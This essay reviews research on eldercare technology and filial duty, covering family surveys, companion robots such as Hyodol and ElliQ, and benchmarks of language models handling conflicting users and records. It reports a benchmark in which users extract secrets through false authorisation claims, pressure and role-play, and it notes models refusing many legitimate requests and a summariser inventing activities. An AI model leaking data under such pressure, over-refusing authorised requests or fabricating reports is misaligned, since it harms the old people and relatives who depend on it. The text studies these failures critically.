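Many middle-aged people have children at home as well as ageing parents. In *Eldercare or childcare*, Zhong and Peng (2024) studied how urban Chinese families divide their time and money between the two. In a telephone survey of 2,439 married or divorced city residents under 60, those who wanted longer leave for mothers had about three times the odds of wanting day centres for old people as those who did not. Zhong and Peng infer that the two generations compete for care within the family. That inference is rather weak, because respondents could choose as many kinds of support as they liked, and people who choose one kind tend to choose others.

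Their interviews with 12 well-off families in Guangzhou are more convincing. Parents planned their children's lives around fixed points, such as the ages of three and six and the school entrance exams. When asked about care for their own parents, they said things like "haven't thought that far ahead". But when an older parent fell seriously ill, they acted quickly, finding hospitals, talking to doctors and paying the bills. One woman, an only child, had a three-year-old, a disabled parent and another parent with cancer, and was short of time even with a live-in carer.

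These children weren't callous, and most of their parents could still look after themselves. But a son or daughter often takes charge in a crisis after years of knowing little about the parent's daily life. One woman who lived with her father said that a child who lives elsewhere may be of little use at a medical appointment, because the doctor asks about everyday history. If a care agent gave such a child authority in an emergency, it would be taking instructions from someone who might know less about the parent than a neighbour does.

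### When help lowers well-being

Even well-meant help from children can harm their parents. *Filial Piety Across Sociocultural Context and the Life Span* (Kyeong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study of older Singaporeans by Ang and Malhotra, which found that practical help from children, such as doing the housework, may lower parents' well-being if it undermines their sense of mastery or control.

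This helps explain many family quarrels about groceries. Suppose the widow's daughter notices that her mother keeps forgetting milk and sets the device to order the shopping every week. The fridge is fuller, but her mother no longer goes to the shop or decides what to eat. If the device instead asked the widow what she needed and offered to add milk, she would get help and still decide what to eat. Zengzi did something similar when he asked his father who should have the leftovers.

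Filial belief seems to be good for some sons and daughters. Kyeong and colleagues cite a study in which people high in reciprocal filial piety were more satisfied with their lives, and people high in authoritarian filial piety were less satisfied. The study covered sons and daughters in general, not just those nursing a parent, and contented people may simply find it easier to feel grateful to their parents. Still, the finding fits the "moral pillar" that carers in Zhejiang described. If a daughter cares for her mother out of affection, an AI would not help her by saying she needn't bother. But the same belief could keep another daughter from admitting that she needs help.

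### Whether abuse breaches the role

Defenders of family duties have a good reply to the figures on abuse. A son who steals from his mother is failing at the role that was supposed to give him authority, so the role can't license the theft. The Hunan questionnaire supports this reply, since it counts a child's refusal to visit or support a parent as mistreatment. Role ethics can also explain why theft by a son seems worse than theft by a stranger.

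This seems right as moral philosophy, but it doesn't protect anyone unless the care agent can tell that a breach has happened. Suppose the son who has moved back in is taking his mother's money, and he sets up the device. He tells it that his mother is confused about money, that he handles the bank, that calls from her sister upset her, and that she no longer needs the home helper. A devoted son might truthfully say all of this. If the agent learns the family's roles from him, it will block the sister's calls, cancel the helper and refer questions about money to him, and it will treat all of these actions as respect for filial care.

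Care managers, the professionals who arrange care insurance services, are particularly important in reporting abuse. In Japan, they were among those who reported it in 57.2% of cases where the victim was using these services, but in only 12.2% of cases where the victim had never used them. Abuse was severe in 20.5% of cases among people using services, compared with 36.2% among those who had stopped. The services may not explain the whole difference, since families who refuse them may differ in other ways, but a son who wants to hide abuse has a reason to cancel them.

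The defender could argue that other relatives might notice the abuse instead, since family members keep an eye on each other. This argument has some merit, especially when the abuser is a husband and a daughter would object. But relatives made up only 7.1% of the people who reported suspected abuse by family carers in Japan, compared with 35.6% for the police and 24.4% for care managers. Some relatives presumably deal with the problem privately, and others may not want to know.

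An agent that followed the old woman's wishes would do better against the thieving son, because she would want her sister's calls, but worse if she was protecting him. Han (2026), in *D-Report*, puts the self-reporting rate among Korean victims of elder abuse at 2%, and attributes this to fear that their relatives will be punished. A mother who hides her son's violence is doing roughly what Confucius praised when he said that fathers cover up for their sons. The *Xunzi*'s exception for orders that endanger a parent is a better guide here, because a parent's request to tell no one is reasonable after a harmless fall but much less so after a beating.

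### Protections that don't depend on the family

Some protections must therefore apply whatever the family's roles are and whoever describes them. An old person must be able to reach someone outside the family without a relative's permission or knowledge. No relative should be able to use a care agent to keep her indoors, cut off her visitors or take control of her money just because he says she can't manage it. If a relative may be causing the harm, the agent shouldn't send him the warning or treat his explanation as final. These protections rest on what anyone is owed as a person, so they would still apply even if role ethics were right about nearly everything else.

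Abused old people also need someone outside the family to call. Korea has 20 shelters for them, according to Han and Lee (2026), and its ministry is expanding a system that leaves AI counsellors and remote monitoring devices in households at high risk of repeat abuse, even after caseworkers have closed the case. The state uses this system to watch the family on the old person's behalf. The China National Committee on Ageing reports that laws in force since January 2026 provide for village and neighbourhood committees to have a body responsible for old people, women and children. In one year, mayors in Japan made 70.4% of the guardianship applications for abused old people who had entered or were entering the guardianship system.

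Outside reporting also has drawbacks. Korean agencies confirmed abuse in only about 30% of the reports they received. Some of the rest were surely real but hard to prove, and others must have been mistakes. A fall can leave the same kind of bruise as a blow, so a device that called the police about every bruise would put many innocent daughters through an investigation and lead old people to hide their falls.

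### Old people without children to call on

About 10% of the people in the Hunan survey had no living children. They reported less abuse by relatives than others did (10.8%, against 16.7% among people with three or more children), though the groups may have differed in age, income and much else. An older person with fewer relatives has fewer who could mistreat them, but also fewer who would notice if they didn't get out of bed.

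A care agent built around the duties of sons and daughters would have little to offer a childless woman of 85. Her nearest relative may be a niece she hasn't seen for 20 years, while her closest friend may do everything a daughter would. An agent that looked for the nearest relative would call the niece instead of the friend. It wouldn't need a theory of the family to avoid this mistake if it asked the woman whom she trusted.

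Estranged parents are harder to help, because their records list a son or daughter to call. Some of these children abandoned a parent who did nothing to deserve it, while others left because the parent beat them, and owe little or nothing. The agent usually can't tell which, and the parent's account may be no more reliable than the child's. Calling the child against the parent's wishes could renew old distress for either of them, or bring an abuser back into the house. A neighbour with a spare key is probably a better emergency contact for these parents.

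## Field studies of care technology shared by parents and children

Emergencies are rare, so most of what a care agent could tell a family concerns ordinary days. Few researchers have studied how months of such reports affect a parent and an adult child. Li, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, followed one American mother and her son for 93 days.

### A mother, her son and a daily summary

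Li and colleagues first interviewed 12 relatives and two older people, and showed them sample summaries of another older person's days. Most of the relatives wanted more detail. One granddaughter read that the Wi-Fi had disconnected and wondered whether this was "Grandma's fault", although the data came from a stranger. Neither older person objected to anything, and one called herself "an open book". The researchers concluded that sample summaries wouldn't reveal what people mind sharing, so they stopped interviewing and put the system in a home.

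The mother was 81, healthy, and lived alone with her dog in a retirement community in the southeastern United States. Her only child, a 51-year-old son, lived 20 minutes away and spoke to her by phone on Sundays. The researchers fitted her flat with 33 sensors in the rooms and on doors, cupboards and appliances, and she wore a smartwatch. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turned the readings into a short summary of her day. She had about an hour to delete sentences or stop the whole summary before it went to her son automatically.

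The system delivered a summary on 90 of the 93 days. The mother logged in on 95.6% of those days and her son on 90.0%. These rates are high, but both were in a paid study with regular interviews, and the son said he checked partly to give the researchers useful feedback. In the last 23 days, when interviews were only monthly, he looked on 78.3% of days, his lowest rate. Still, both asked to keep the summaries after the study ended.

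The mother first complained that the summaries were inaccurate. When the researchers went through several days of summaries with her, they found only one factual error, about when she had got up. She was bothered that the summary "makes it look like I do absolutely nothing". All the sensors were indoors, so on a day when she had walked the dog and been out, the summary was mostly about the kitchen. She knew what she had done, but she worried about how she looked to her son.

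This problem is separate from who may decide, who may know and who owes care. She was happy for her son to know about her days and could delete any sentence, but deleting sentences about the kitchen wouldn't tell him about the walk. The researchers changed the system to give more weight to her trips outside. She could also write to him herself. During the one illness in the study, when she had a fever and a bad cough, the sensor-based summary described that time as "restful". She left the sentence in and sent her son a message that the day had been awful.

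Reassurance also caused trouble. The son liked reading about his mother's heart rate and breathing, so the researchers had the system explain unusual readings. He welcomed the explanations, but she feared they would alarm him. He wasn't alarmed to read that her heart rate had dropped to 54 at four in the morning, and assumed she was asleep. She didn't know this, because they had cancelled their Sunday call and hadn't spoken by phone for about two weeks. She told the researchers that they probably knew better than she did what he got out of the summaries. Later she deleted a sentence about a "spike" in her heart rate, though she was willing to share such things if they interested him. Her preferences depended on his, much as the model of mutual concern predicts, but she had to guess what his were.

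The researchers also gave the system her daily routine so that it would stop making her look idle. It then reported a nap on a day when she had been at the doctor's, and a yoga class she hadn't attended. She sent her son a correction and suggested that the summary "should just say - mom woke up the a.m. Alive!" He took this as a joke, but the researchers saw it as a sign of growing frustration. A stronger model would probably fabricate fewer activities, but it still couldn't report a walk that no sensor had picked up. An agent that predicts people's behavior from their family roles could similarly report a son's Sunday visit that never happened.

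The mother deleted only ten sentences during the study, on three days. Her son couldn't see that she had deleted anything. When he realised this during an interview, he said he didn't mind. Invisible deletions would help the widow, because few people would notice one sentence missing from a repetitive summary, whereas her daughter might guess her secret if the device declined to answer. But a child who knows about the delete button can't treat an uneventful summary as proof of an uneventful night. This family hardly tested the arrangement, since the mother said there was nothing she was absolutely unwilling to share.

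The summaries also led the mother to expect her son to "glance at it every day to make sure I woke up", though she didn't expect a reply when she wrote that she was ill. If Sommers is right that children owe what their parents legitimately expect, installing a device can create a small new duty for a son. Her son missed about five of the last 23 mornings. Nothing went wrong on those days, but a mother who relies on a daily check is less protected than she thinks if her son has begun to skip it.

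The summaries didn't reduce how often the pair phoned or emailed each other. Li and colleagues call them almost a least-likely case for dramatic tension, because the mother needed little care and the two got on well. There was also no sibling to disagree with. The same frictions would probably be worse in a family with more at stake, but a study of one pair can't show how common they are.

### What paid carers expect

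Sensors in an old person's home also record the people who work there. In *We Are the Dirty Hands*, Green, Ruth and colleagues (2026) describe two workshops they held in the United States in 2024 with 18 home aides and six nursing assistants. They showed the workers a hypothetical system with home sensors, a voice assistant for the old person and an app for the carer. Nobody had used the system, so the results are predictions, but nine of the 24 workers had done care work for more than ten years.

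Some aides thought such a system could help them stand up to families. One said relatives have "a fixed mindset about their loved one". A client's family friend had told her that the client had Alzheimer's disease, when the client had two psychiatric conditions, and the resulting care upset the client. Others said families didn't believe them when they reported that a client was rude, and that a camera would prove it. But the camera would also give the family more power over the aide. Relatives already sent messages such as "Can you not do my mom like that", and the aide who reported this wanted a sign to show carers when the family was watching.

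Aides also mediate between clients and their relatives, and some hoped the system would help. One suggested that it could set up times for clients to talk with their families. Another asked what would happen if a client didn't want to talk. "You can always try, you know," the first replied, and suggested telling the client that her son is on the phone. Many kind people would do this, but it puts some pressure on a client who is entitled to refuse. An aide in the room can see the client's face and drop the subject, while a device that arranged calls would need a rule for when to stop.

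The aides judged monitoring differently when it was aimed at someone else. They designed mute buttons and cameras they could switch off to limit monitoring of themselves. One wanted dummy cameras, which would make clients behave without recording the carer. But they also designed a body camera, an ankle monitor and a leash for clients, and one aide approved of technology that would catch a client with diabetes secretly eating chocolate. The relatives Li and colleagues interviewed also wanted plenty of detail about someone else's day. Adding up the preferences of relatives and carers could therefore lead a designer to heavy surveillance of the only person who lives in the home.

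Green and colleagues also show that an alert can leave a carer responsible for something she can't deal with. A nursing assistant who receives a worrying reading can pass it to a nurse, but a home aide is usually alone. One aide had already taken the blame when an unfamiliar heated toilet burned a client. A care agent built around role obligations should therefore send a warning to someone with the training and authority to act on it, who may not be the nearest person. Several aides had a more basic worry, which one expressed by asking, "Does [this system] take away my job?"

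Care staff can also enjoy being watched by a family. *Living with a robot at home* describes a Canadian study in which relatives visited care-home residents through telepresence robots, which let a distant person see and talk through a screen. It reports that one relative called while a staff member was giving care, watched, and thanked the staff, and that a staff member found this motivating. This relative was visible to the staff, whereas the American aides were imagining or remembering relatives who watched without being seen.

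Telepresence robots also helped relatives do what they believed they owed. In *The Impact of Telepresence Robots on Family Caregivers and Residents*, relatives of people in long-term care said the robots reduced their stress and guilt. One wife had felt bad about missing a day because her husband was expecting her. A daughter with two young children had to travel two hours for each visit. The robot let both women keep their relatives company without making the journey.

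### Hyodol, the doll that plays a grandchild

Hyodol is a Korean companion doll. Geo News reports a company figure of about 14,500 in use in South Korea, including dolls that individuals own, governments rent out and nursing homes use. According to Aju Daily, 137 local governments had adopted it by 2023.

Welfare workers receive health recordings with the user's consent. The company says it uses all other voice recordings only internally, to train the doll's chatbot. Children have a smaller part in the published accounts. *AI Robots and Dolls for Elderly Care* (Jung and Kim, 2026) reanalyses interviews published in 2022 by the Korean researcher Song Moon-Sun. The seven interviewees lived alone and had used the doll for five to ten months. One 77-year-old woman became violently sick at night after eating old kimbap. She pressed the doll's hand, which alerts a chosen contact, and her daughter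 rushed over from another city. The daughter had also recorded a message for cold days, telling her mother not to go out. "From that day on, it looked really adorable to me," the mother said.

The old woman decides whether to use the emergency button. If the widow had a Hyodol and wanted nobody to know about her fall, she wouldn't press its hand. Everyday information is shared separately from emergency calls, and in these accounts a welfare worker learns more about an ordinary week than the daughter does. That is a strange result for a doll named after filial piety, though it may suit a mother who has fallen out with her children.

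The script is also strange because the old person does much of the caring. When she comes home, the doll says, "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day", and asks to come along next time. It also asks her to pat its head, hold its hand and share snacks that it can't eat. Kim Ji-hee, who heads the company, wanted the doll to depend on its user because many older Koreans worked all their lives to provide for their families and feel empty when nobody needs them. There is some truth in this. Zengzi's father liked having leftovers to give away, and one of Song's participants cut up an old dress so that she and the doll could match.

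A doll that plays a grandchild and seems to wait all day for its user can give a lonely woman a reason to stay home, whether or not the role deceives anyone. One of the seven users felt uneasy about going out without the doll because it seemed to want to come. Another felt "empty and fearful" when it went away for repair. The doll can also seem safer than a daughter, who might sometimes hurt her mother. In an AFP report carried by Geo News, Bang Chun-ja said that nothing at her age is harder than "being hurt by people", and that the doll never hurts her.

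Jung and Kim worry that a doll with filial piety in its name could normalize automating family duties and excuse relatives from taking part. The interviews can't settle this because Song deliberately chose people without family nearby, to see the doll's effect more clearly, so there were few visits for it to replace. Some users had children who had emigrated, and one was estranged from hers. To find out whether children visit less once a doll arrives, researchers would have to study old people whose children already visit.

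The evidence on mood is encouraging but weak. In 2021, The Asia Business Daily's *AI Companion Robot Hyodol Caring for Elderly Living Alone* reported on 42 users aged 67 to 98, whose average depression score fell from 5.76 to 4.69 out of 15 over six months. The article gives no figures for similar people without the robot, so extra attention from welfare staff or the passing of time might explain the change. *Effects of Social Care Robots on Depression and Psychosocial Well-being*, a systematic review, found short-term reductions in depressive symptoms across several kinds of robot, but in several studies the benefits shrank over time.

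*Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Social Robot by Family Caregivers* covers 27 family carers under 60 in a randomised trial where old people with cognitive impairment used a robot at home for six weeks. The trial was Korean, though *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* places it in China. Hyodol lists it among research on its own doll and names the researchers as Kim Sugyeong and three colleagues at Kangwon National University.

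The trial measured two parts of the burden of care. Role strain is roughly the pressure that caring puts on the rest of a carer's life, such as her job, and personal strain is how distressing she finds the caring itself. The 19 carers in the robot group had less role strain than the eight in the control group, according to the Israeli paper, which mentions no difference in personal strain. This pattern makes sense, since a doll that reminds a father to take his tablets might save his daughter time without making his dementia less distressing for her.

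But the groups of 19 and eight were very small. In a simple comparison between them, the true difference would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Few treatments have an effect that large, and trials this small tend to exaggerate the effects they do find. The carers also knew whether they had a robot. University researchers ran the trial, but the company uses the result to promote the doll, and the same professor's team surveyed the 42 users. The finding is worth testing in a larger trial, ideally over a year and with visits counted too.

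### ElliQ and its makers' code

ElliQ is a companion robot that looks like a desk lamp with a touch screen beside it, and has no face. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, designed it for people who live alone, at first in the United States. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's code of ethics, an article by its chief executive and an internal document on the robot's character. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the company, one of them as chief executive. The preprint is therefore a good source for what the makers intend, but it has no data on whether ElliQ behaves as intended or on how its users fare.

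The code defines the user as the old person who lives with ElliQ, even if a son or daughter has paid for it. During development, the team asked whether a carer who pays should have any claim on the data, and decided that the robot may share data only with the user's explicit and specific permission. If the widow had an ElliQ and hadn't agreed to reports about falls, her daughter would learn nothing from it in the morning. The team gave the parent this control even though, according to the chief executive, they began from the child's point of view, by asking "What kind of AI would we trust to live alongside our own parents?"

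A daughter can still suggest goals for her mother, such as walking more, but ElliQ asks the mother first and promotes a goal only if she agrees. Doctors and other professionals have more authority. Once the user has connected them to ElliQ, they can set some goals themselves, such as medication instructions and appointment reminders. The design therefore gives people different powers according to their roles, although the code describes the user's wishes as guiding everything.

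ElliQ can't access or manage a user's financial data, even if she asks it to. This protects her from a son who has talked her into handing over her savings, without anyone having to find out whether he is honest. It also means that a woman with poor eyesight and an honest son can't get the robot's help with her bank statements. Given how often relatives take old people's money, this trade-off seems reasonable.

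The "Human Connection First" principle requires ElliQ to strengthen relationships between people, not replace them. ElliQ may suggest that the user ring a friend or relative, and it limits how often it starts a conversation each day. Hyodol's greeting works in nearly the opposite way. ElliQ's code gives no figure for the daily limit, and by its wording the limit applies only to conversations ElliQ starts, so a lonely user could apparently talk to it all day. Berlinger and colleagues recommend that companion robots limit the time people spend with them, which would be a stronger rule.

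The code supports family relationships because they are good for the user, and does not address what a son owes his mother. In practice this may not matter much. A robot that suggests ringing the son does the same thing whether its makers believe in filial duty or in the health benefits of company. The difference would appear if the widow said she no longer cared whether he rang. ElliQ's makers would presumably have the robot drop the subject. A defender of family duties might agree, since the robot has no standing to reproach the son, but would still think he ought to ring.

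### What old people and relatives say they want

Song and Xu (2026), in *A Study of Emerging Changes in Filial Piety Expectations*, report that older Chinese people are generally optimistic about technology as part of filial care. They value digital health services but worry about data security and about seeing less of their children. Song and Xu conclude that children need to combine technical help with emotional care, because help through technology alone can leave parents feeling alienated. Their qualitative data can't show how many Chinese parents feel this way.

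The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports that researchers at Kyung Hee University in Seoul asked 104 people aged 65 or over, living in the community in Korea, what they wanted from robots and similar machines. The most popular answer, at 32.7%, was safety checks while they bathed or used the toilet, where they might be expected to want the most privacy. Help with getting to the bathroom at night came next at 30.8%, a difference of two people.

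In the same survey, 29.8% worried that fewer people would visit them. Even if the 104 respondents were a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 21% to 39%, but a fear this common deserves an answer. The most common worry, shared by 41.3%, was that the machines would be hard to use. The report's "caregivers" were 115 nursing home workers, not relatives. They mostly wanted help with moving and lifting people, which they rated as their heaviest burden, so we can learn little from their answers about what a daughter wants to know.

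Relatives can be far more hostile. Of the 20 Arab carers in the Israeli study, all of them sons or daughters, 18 rejected a robot even for a few hours. All 20 were responding to an invented case about a widow called Dahlia and her three children, not to a robot in use. Some preferred a nursing home, because there the parent would at least be among people. The carers did like the idea of sensors, even though a system that tracks someone's movements intrudes more than a robot that fetches water. A concern with duty would explain this better than a concern with privacy, since a sensor alerts a son when he is needed, while the robot does what he thinks he should be doing himself.

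One of the two exceptions, a daughter, set a sensible limit. She said a robot could prepare Dahlia's food, but the children must be there while it does so and eat with her. This is close to what Keller's theory of special goods implies.

People usually used the robots that researchers put in their homes, at least for a while. Leung, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Presence of Humanoid Social Robots at Home*, placed a robot called Ka Ka in Hong Kong homes for two weeks, with four older adults and three family carers taking part. The older adults used it every day, mostly for talking, music, reminders and the weather report, though novelty could easily explain two weeks of use.

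Sun, Ankenbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Solutions for Community-Based Older Adult Care*, interviewed 24 people in Shanghai and observed six residential communities and three technology companies. The city pairs retired people aged 75 or under with people over 75 who live alone. The researchers found these "older partners" irreplaceable. Technology made care easier to manage, but caused problems when it broke down or took over part of a carer's job. Most of the funding had nonetheless gone to private technology companies. Sun and colleagues conclude that technology should support human care, not replace it.

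### Whether the conflicts differ between regions

In the East Asian studies, the main worry is that children will stop visiting, while in the North American ones it is what relatives and employers will see. The studies looked at different machines and different people, so Confucianism may not explain the contrast. Li and colleagues built a system to send a mother's data to her son, so they found arguments about data. Hyodol is designed for companionship, and Song chose users with little family around them, so the discussion was about absent children. In Korea, researchers interviewed users in one study and measured carers' strain in another, and neither method would reveal a quarrel between a particular parent and child.

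The worries also appear across regions. The makers of ElliQ, which many of its users know from American pilot schemes, wrote a rule against replacing human contact, and the older people whom Song and Xu studied worried about their data. Public supply also extends beyond Korea. New York State piloted ElliQ in 2022, and Washington State's Medicaid programme, which pays for poorer people's health care, began covering it in 2026. The American home aides are hard to classify by region. All 18 were Pacific Islanders, and one explained that so many Tongan women become carers when they move to the United States because Tongans grow up looking after their parents.

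A strong sense of family duty doesn't predict what people think of care robots either. The Israeli paper cites studies in which people in Japan were more positive about them than people in Ireland and Finland, which the researchers attributed partly to Japan's familiarity with robots and its government's support for them. It also cites a survey of Israeli Jews in which more collectivist respondents were more negative. A company therefore shouldn't assume that a Korean family will welcome a doll, or that an American family will be more concerned about data.

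A better comparison would ask parents and children in several countries the same questions about the same information. *A Glimpse, Not a Gaze* (Li, Katsuragawa and Wallace, 2026) describes a planned ten-day Canadian study that could serve as a model. Several times a day, a parent and an adult child will each see an AI-generated sketch of what they are doing, and say whether they would share it and whether they would want a similar one from the other. Their answers would directly measure how far the two disagree. But the study will accept only pairs who actively communicate, so the widow might qualify with her daughter but probably not with her son.

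## Controlled tests of how language models handle roles and conflicting users

Families who join field studies mostly get along, so these studies seldom show what a care agent would do if a mother and daughter gave it incompatible instructions. Researchers can test this more directly by inventing users, giving their instructions to a language model and scoring what it does.

### Several users and one assistant

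Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, did this with 26 models and released the test as Muses-Bench. They start from a formula for choosing an action *a*:

maximise Σ wᵢ Uᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), where a must belong to F(C_share, Π)

Uᵢ measures how well the action serves user i, given that user's private information Cᵢ and authority pᵢ. wᵢ is the user's priority weight, and C_share is the information that the assistant may use for everyone. F is the set of actions that the written policy Π allows. Under the policy's two kinds of hard rule, an instruction from someone with more authority overrides a conflicting one from someone with less, and private information goes only to people whom the policy authorises.

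The sum is the one from Harsanyi's theorem, and it too leaves open where the weights come from. The hard rules are more useful for a family. One could enforce a family's agreement that the device never passes on conversations, and a designer could write some role obligations as rules too. But the rules, like the weights, have to come from outside the formula. Yang, Zhu and colleagues fix both in advance and test only whether models comply with them.

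Muses-Bench has three tasks. In the first, between two and ten users give instructions and the model has to work out which to follow. For example, a chief executive might order work on a new product to stop while an engineer asks to continue it and blog about it. In the second, the model guards something confidential, such as a salary database, and has a list of who may see it. Other users try to gain access by falsely claiming authorisation, applying pressure or playing a role. In the third, the model schedules a meeting for people who might not say when they are free unless it asks.

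| Model | Choosing whose instructions to follow | Keeping secrets from unauthorised users | Serving authorised users | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing, but it met only 60.4% of legitimate requests. If that result carried over to the widow's home, the device would keep her information from a prying relative, but about four times in ten it would also refuse to give her daughter a fall report that the widow had authorised. GLM-5.3, a model with downloadable weights, did well on both measures, so a developer doesn't have to choose between protecting information and meeting legitimate requests.

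Models also became less reliable at keeping information private as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 for privacy in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth. This matters at home, where the same relative may ask again every morning. A daughter may be sincere when she says "Mum said I could see it" or "I was up all night worrying", but the first is still a claim of authorisation and the second is still pressure. In most models the decline was steepest in the first six rounds and then levelled off, so the results don't imply that models eventually reveal everything. But the test lasted only ten rounds, and a family may use an eldercare system for years.

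How a model treats each family member alone may not predict how it treats them together. Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested this by rerunning conversations with four models, with only one person speaking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept secrets better with one speaker, scoring 89.6 for privacy instead of 78.3. GPT-5.2's score fell from perfect to 68.1, apparently because the presence of legitimate users had helped it follow the policy. All four models served authorised users better when those users were alone. A company that tests its device separately with mothers and daughters could therefore miss how it behaves when both are present.

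Scheduling was hard largely because the models lost track of who had said what. When a single organiser relayed everyone's availability, success rose by 15 to 32 points. A rota shared by a son, a daughter and a home aide is a similar task, and a mistake could mean that nobody comes on a given day. The absolute success rates are less reliable, since they fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played the participants.

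All the scenarios are set in workplaces. In the instruction task, authority runs from 9 or 10 for top executives down to 1 for interns, and Yang, Zhu and colleagues warn against copying this ranking in real products. They think authority should come from an explicit policy based on factors such as ownership, delegation and consent, because relying on seniority could reinforce existing inequalities of power. The warning applies even more to families, where a ranking by age would put the widow in charge of everything, including her daughter's affairs, and a ranking by who pays would put the daughter in charge of her mother. The secrecy task suits families better, because its list of authorised people doesn't depend on rank and the widow could write one herself.

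A further experiment shows that a model can still rely partly on what job titles usually mean when the prompt defines authority differently. The researchers gave the highest authority to the people with the most junior titles, and the prompt stated that authority followed ownership of the task, not the title. Three of the four models tested did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points. A care agent could similarly give "son" or "the person who pays" the authority those labels usually imply, even after the family had told it otherwise.

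Describing everyone's role more carefully had mixed results. Adding a register of identities, roles and authority, with a procedure for conflicts, raised one model's accuracy by 7.3 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8.

### Whether to report a relative

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests models' own judgments about what people owe their relatives, whereas Muses-Bench only tests whether they can apply a hierarchy that someone else has written. In each of its 1,296 short prompts, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The crime varies across four levels of severity, and the culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member. Each prompt ends with one of three questions: is it right to report the crime, do people report it, or do you report it?

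All six models predicted that people would report close relatives less often than strangers. On average across all cases, they predicted reporting only about half the time. But they judged reporting to be right at a median rate above 0.9, and they nearly always answered that they would report the person. In one case, o3-mini judged it right to report a best friend for burglary but predicted that loyalty would stop people from doing so.

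On *Analects* 13.18, these models would mostly disagree with Confucius and side with the son who testified against his father. They seem to have learned that people shield their relatives, but they treat this as a human weakness rather than a duty. The researchers suggest that such a policy may be "internally coherent yet culturally selective".

The answers to "do you report it?" are weak evidence of a disagreement with Confucius, because a model has no father. A neighbour who saw the sheep stolen would have no filial reason to keep quiet, and perhaps a model doesn't either. The judgements about what is right are stronger evidence, since those prompts ask about a person whose own parent may be the culprit.

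Some reluctance to protect relatives who commit crimes is desirable in a care agent. A son who empties his mother's account or hits her is committing fraud or assault, and a model that covered for him out of family loyalty would be dangerous. But the prompts don't identify the victim as a relative or specify who would receive the report. A model's readiness to report a burglar is therefore weak evidence of whether it would tell a daughter about a parent's harmless fall.

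The study has other limits. Its one-line prompts leave out nearly everything a thoughtful person would ask about, and the models could answer only yes or no, with a reason. The prompts were in English, and several models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and o3-mini, are old or small. The researchers also compared the models' predictions of what others would do with four people's answers on 80 scenarios. But those people judged whether each crime *should* be reported, so their answers are a poor check on the predictions.

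### Records that disagree about who decides

A care agent also has to know who holds which role, and its information may conflict. Suppose the widow's daughter says she makes her mother's medical decisions, a clinic's file names the son, and the widow says she decides for herself. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026) tests models on conflicts of this kind. Its benchmark, TANGLE, contains 541 cases in which an assistant's stored memories about a user conflict and nothing in them resolves the conflict. In 227 cases the conflict is between sources, and 15 of these concern who has authority over someone's care.

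Because there is no correct answer, two other models graded each response from 0 to 4 on five criteria: whether it noticed the conflict, explained it, expressed suitable doubt, asked a useful question and stayed faithful to the memories. No model averaged as high as 15 out of 20, and every model scored lowest on asking a useful question. The models could often describe a disagreement but then made a recommendation that ignored it. In a family, a model might note that a daughter's authority is in dispute and then cancel her mother's appointment because the daughter asked.

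A fixed rule, such as always trusting one kind of source, doesn't solve the problem, because it favors that source even when it is out of date or has an interest in the result. A son who steals from his parent can exploit such a rule if the device always believes the relative who set it up. Yang, Xu and colleagues got better results by having the model first choose whether to commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask, verify, defer, or try something reversible. Claude Sonnet 5 then chose to verify in 74% of the conflicts between sources, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still committed to an answer in 40% of them.

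The conflict can also be lost before it reaches the model. Assistants that run for months use separate software to extract facts from old conversations. Of the four such systems tested, the best kept the whole conflict in 91.7% of cases and the worst in 46.2%. A device might store the fact that the daughter handles medical matters but not the fact that her mother objected. Even a model with good judgement would then have no sign of a conflict to ask about.

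Only 15 cases concern authority over care, which is too few to support separate conclusions. The scores above cover many other subjects, including budgets and parcel deliveries. In every case, a single user asks for help, so the people who disagree never argue with the device themselves.

### The language of the question

A mother in Los Angeles might speak to her device in Chinese while her daughter uses English. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the language of a prompt changes a model's moral judgements. They gave 13 open-weight models moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and compared the answers with human judgements.

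The models' judgements differed considerably between languages. On dilemmas that people had also answered in each language, the models' agreement with those people was 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese and 0.32 in Hindi, where 1 is perfect agreement. Speaking to a model in Chinese therefore doesn't reliably produce the judgements of Chinese people. On a set of dilemmas from China, the models did slightly better in Russian than in Chinese.

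The reasoning varied much less across languages than the verdicts did. In every language except Hindi, the most common approach was utilitarianism, which judges an action by its total consequences for everyone. Farid and colleagues found no clear emphasis on harmony or the group in the Chinese reasoning, so designers probably can't rely on a Chinese-speaking model to apply role ethics. But this part of the analysis used answers from only one model, and another model classified the reasoning. The study also left out Korean and Japanese.

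*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested the effect of a question's language separately from that of the user's stated country. The audit collected 840 answers from three models to personal dilemmas, including an eldest child considering a move abroad and a choice between a career and parents' wishes. When the country stayed the same, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave slightly more family-centred advice in the user's own language than in English, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave slightly more individualist advice. Both differences were about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. GPT-5.4 showed no clear effect of language, though naming a country shifted its advice.

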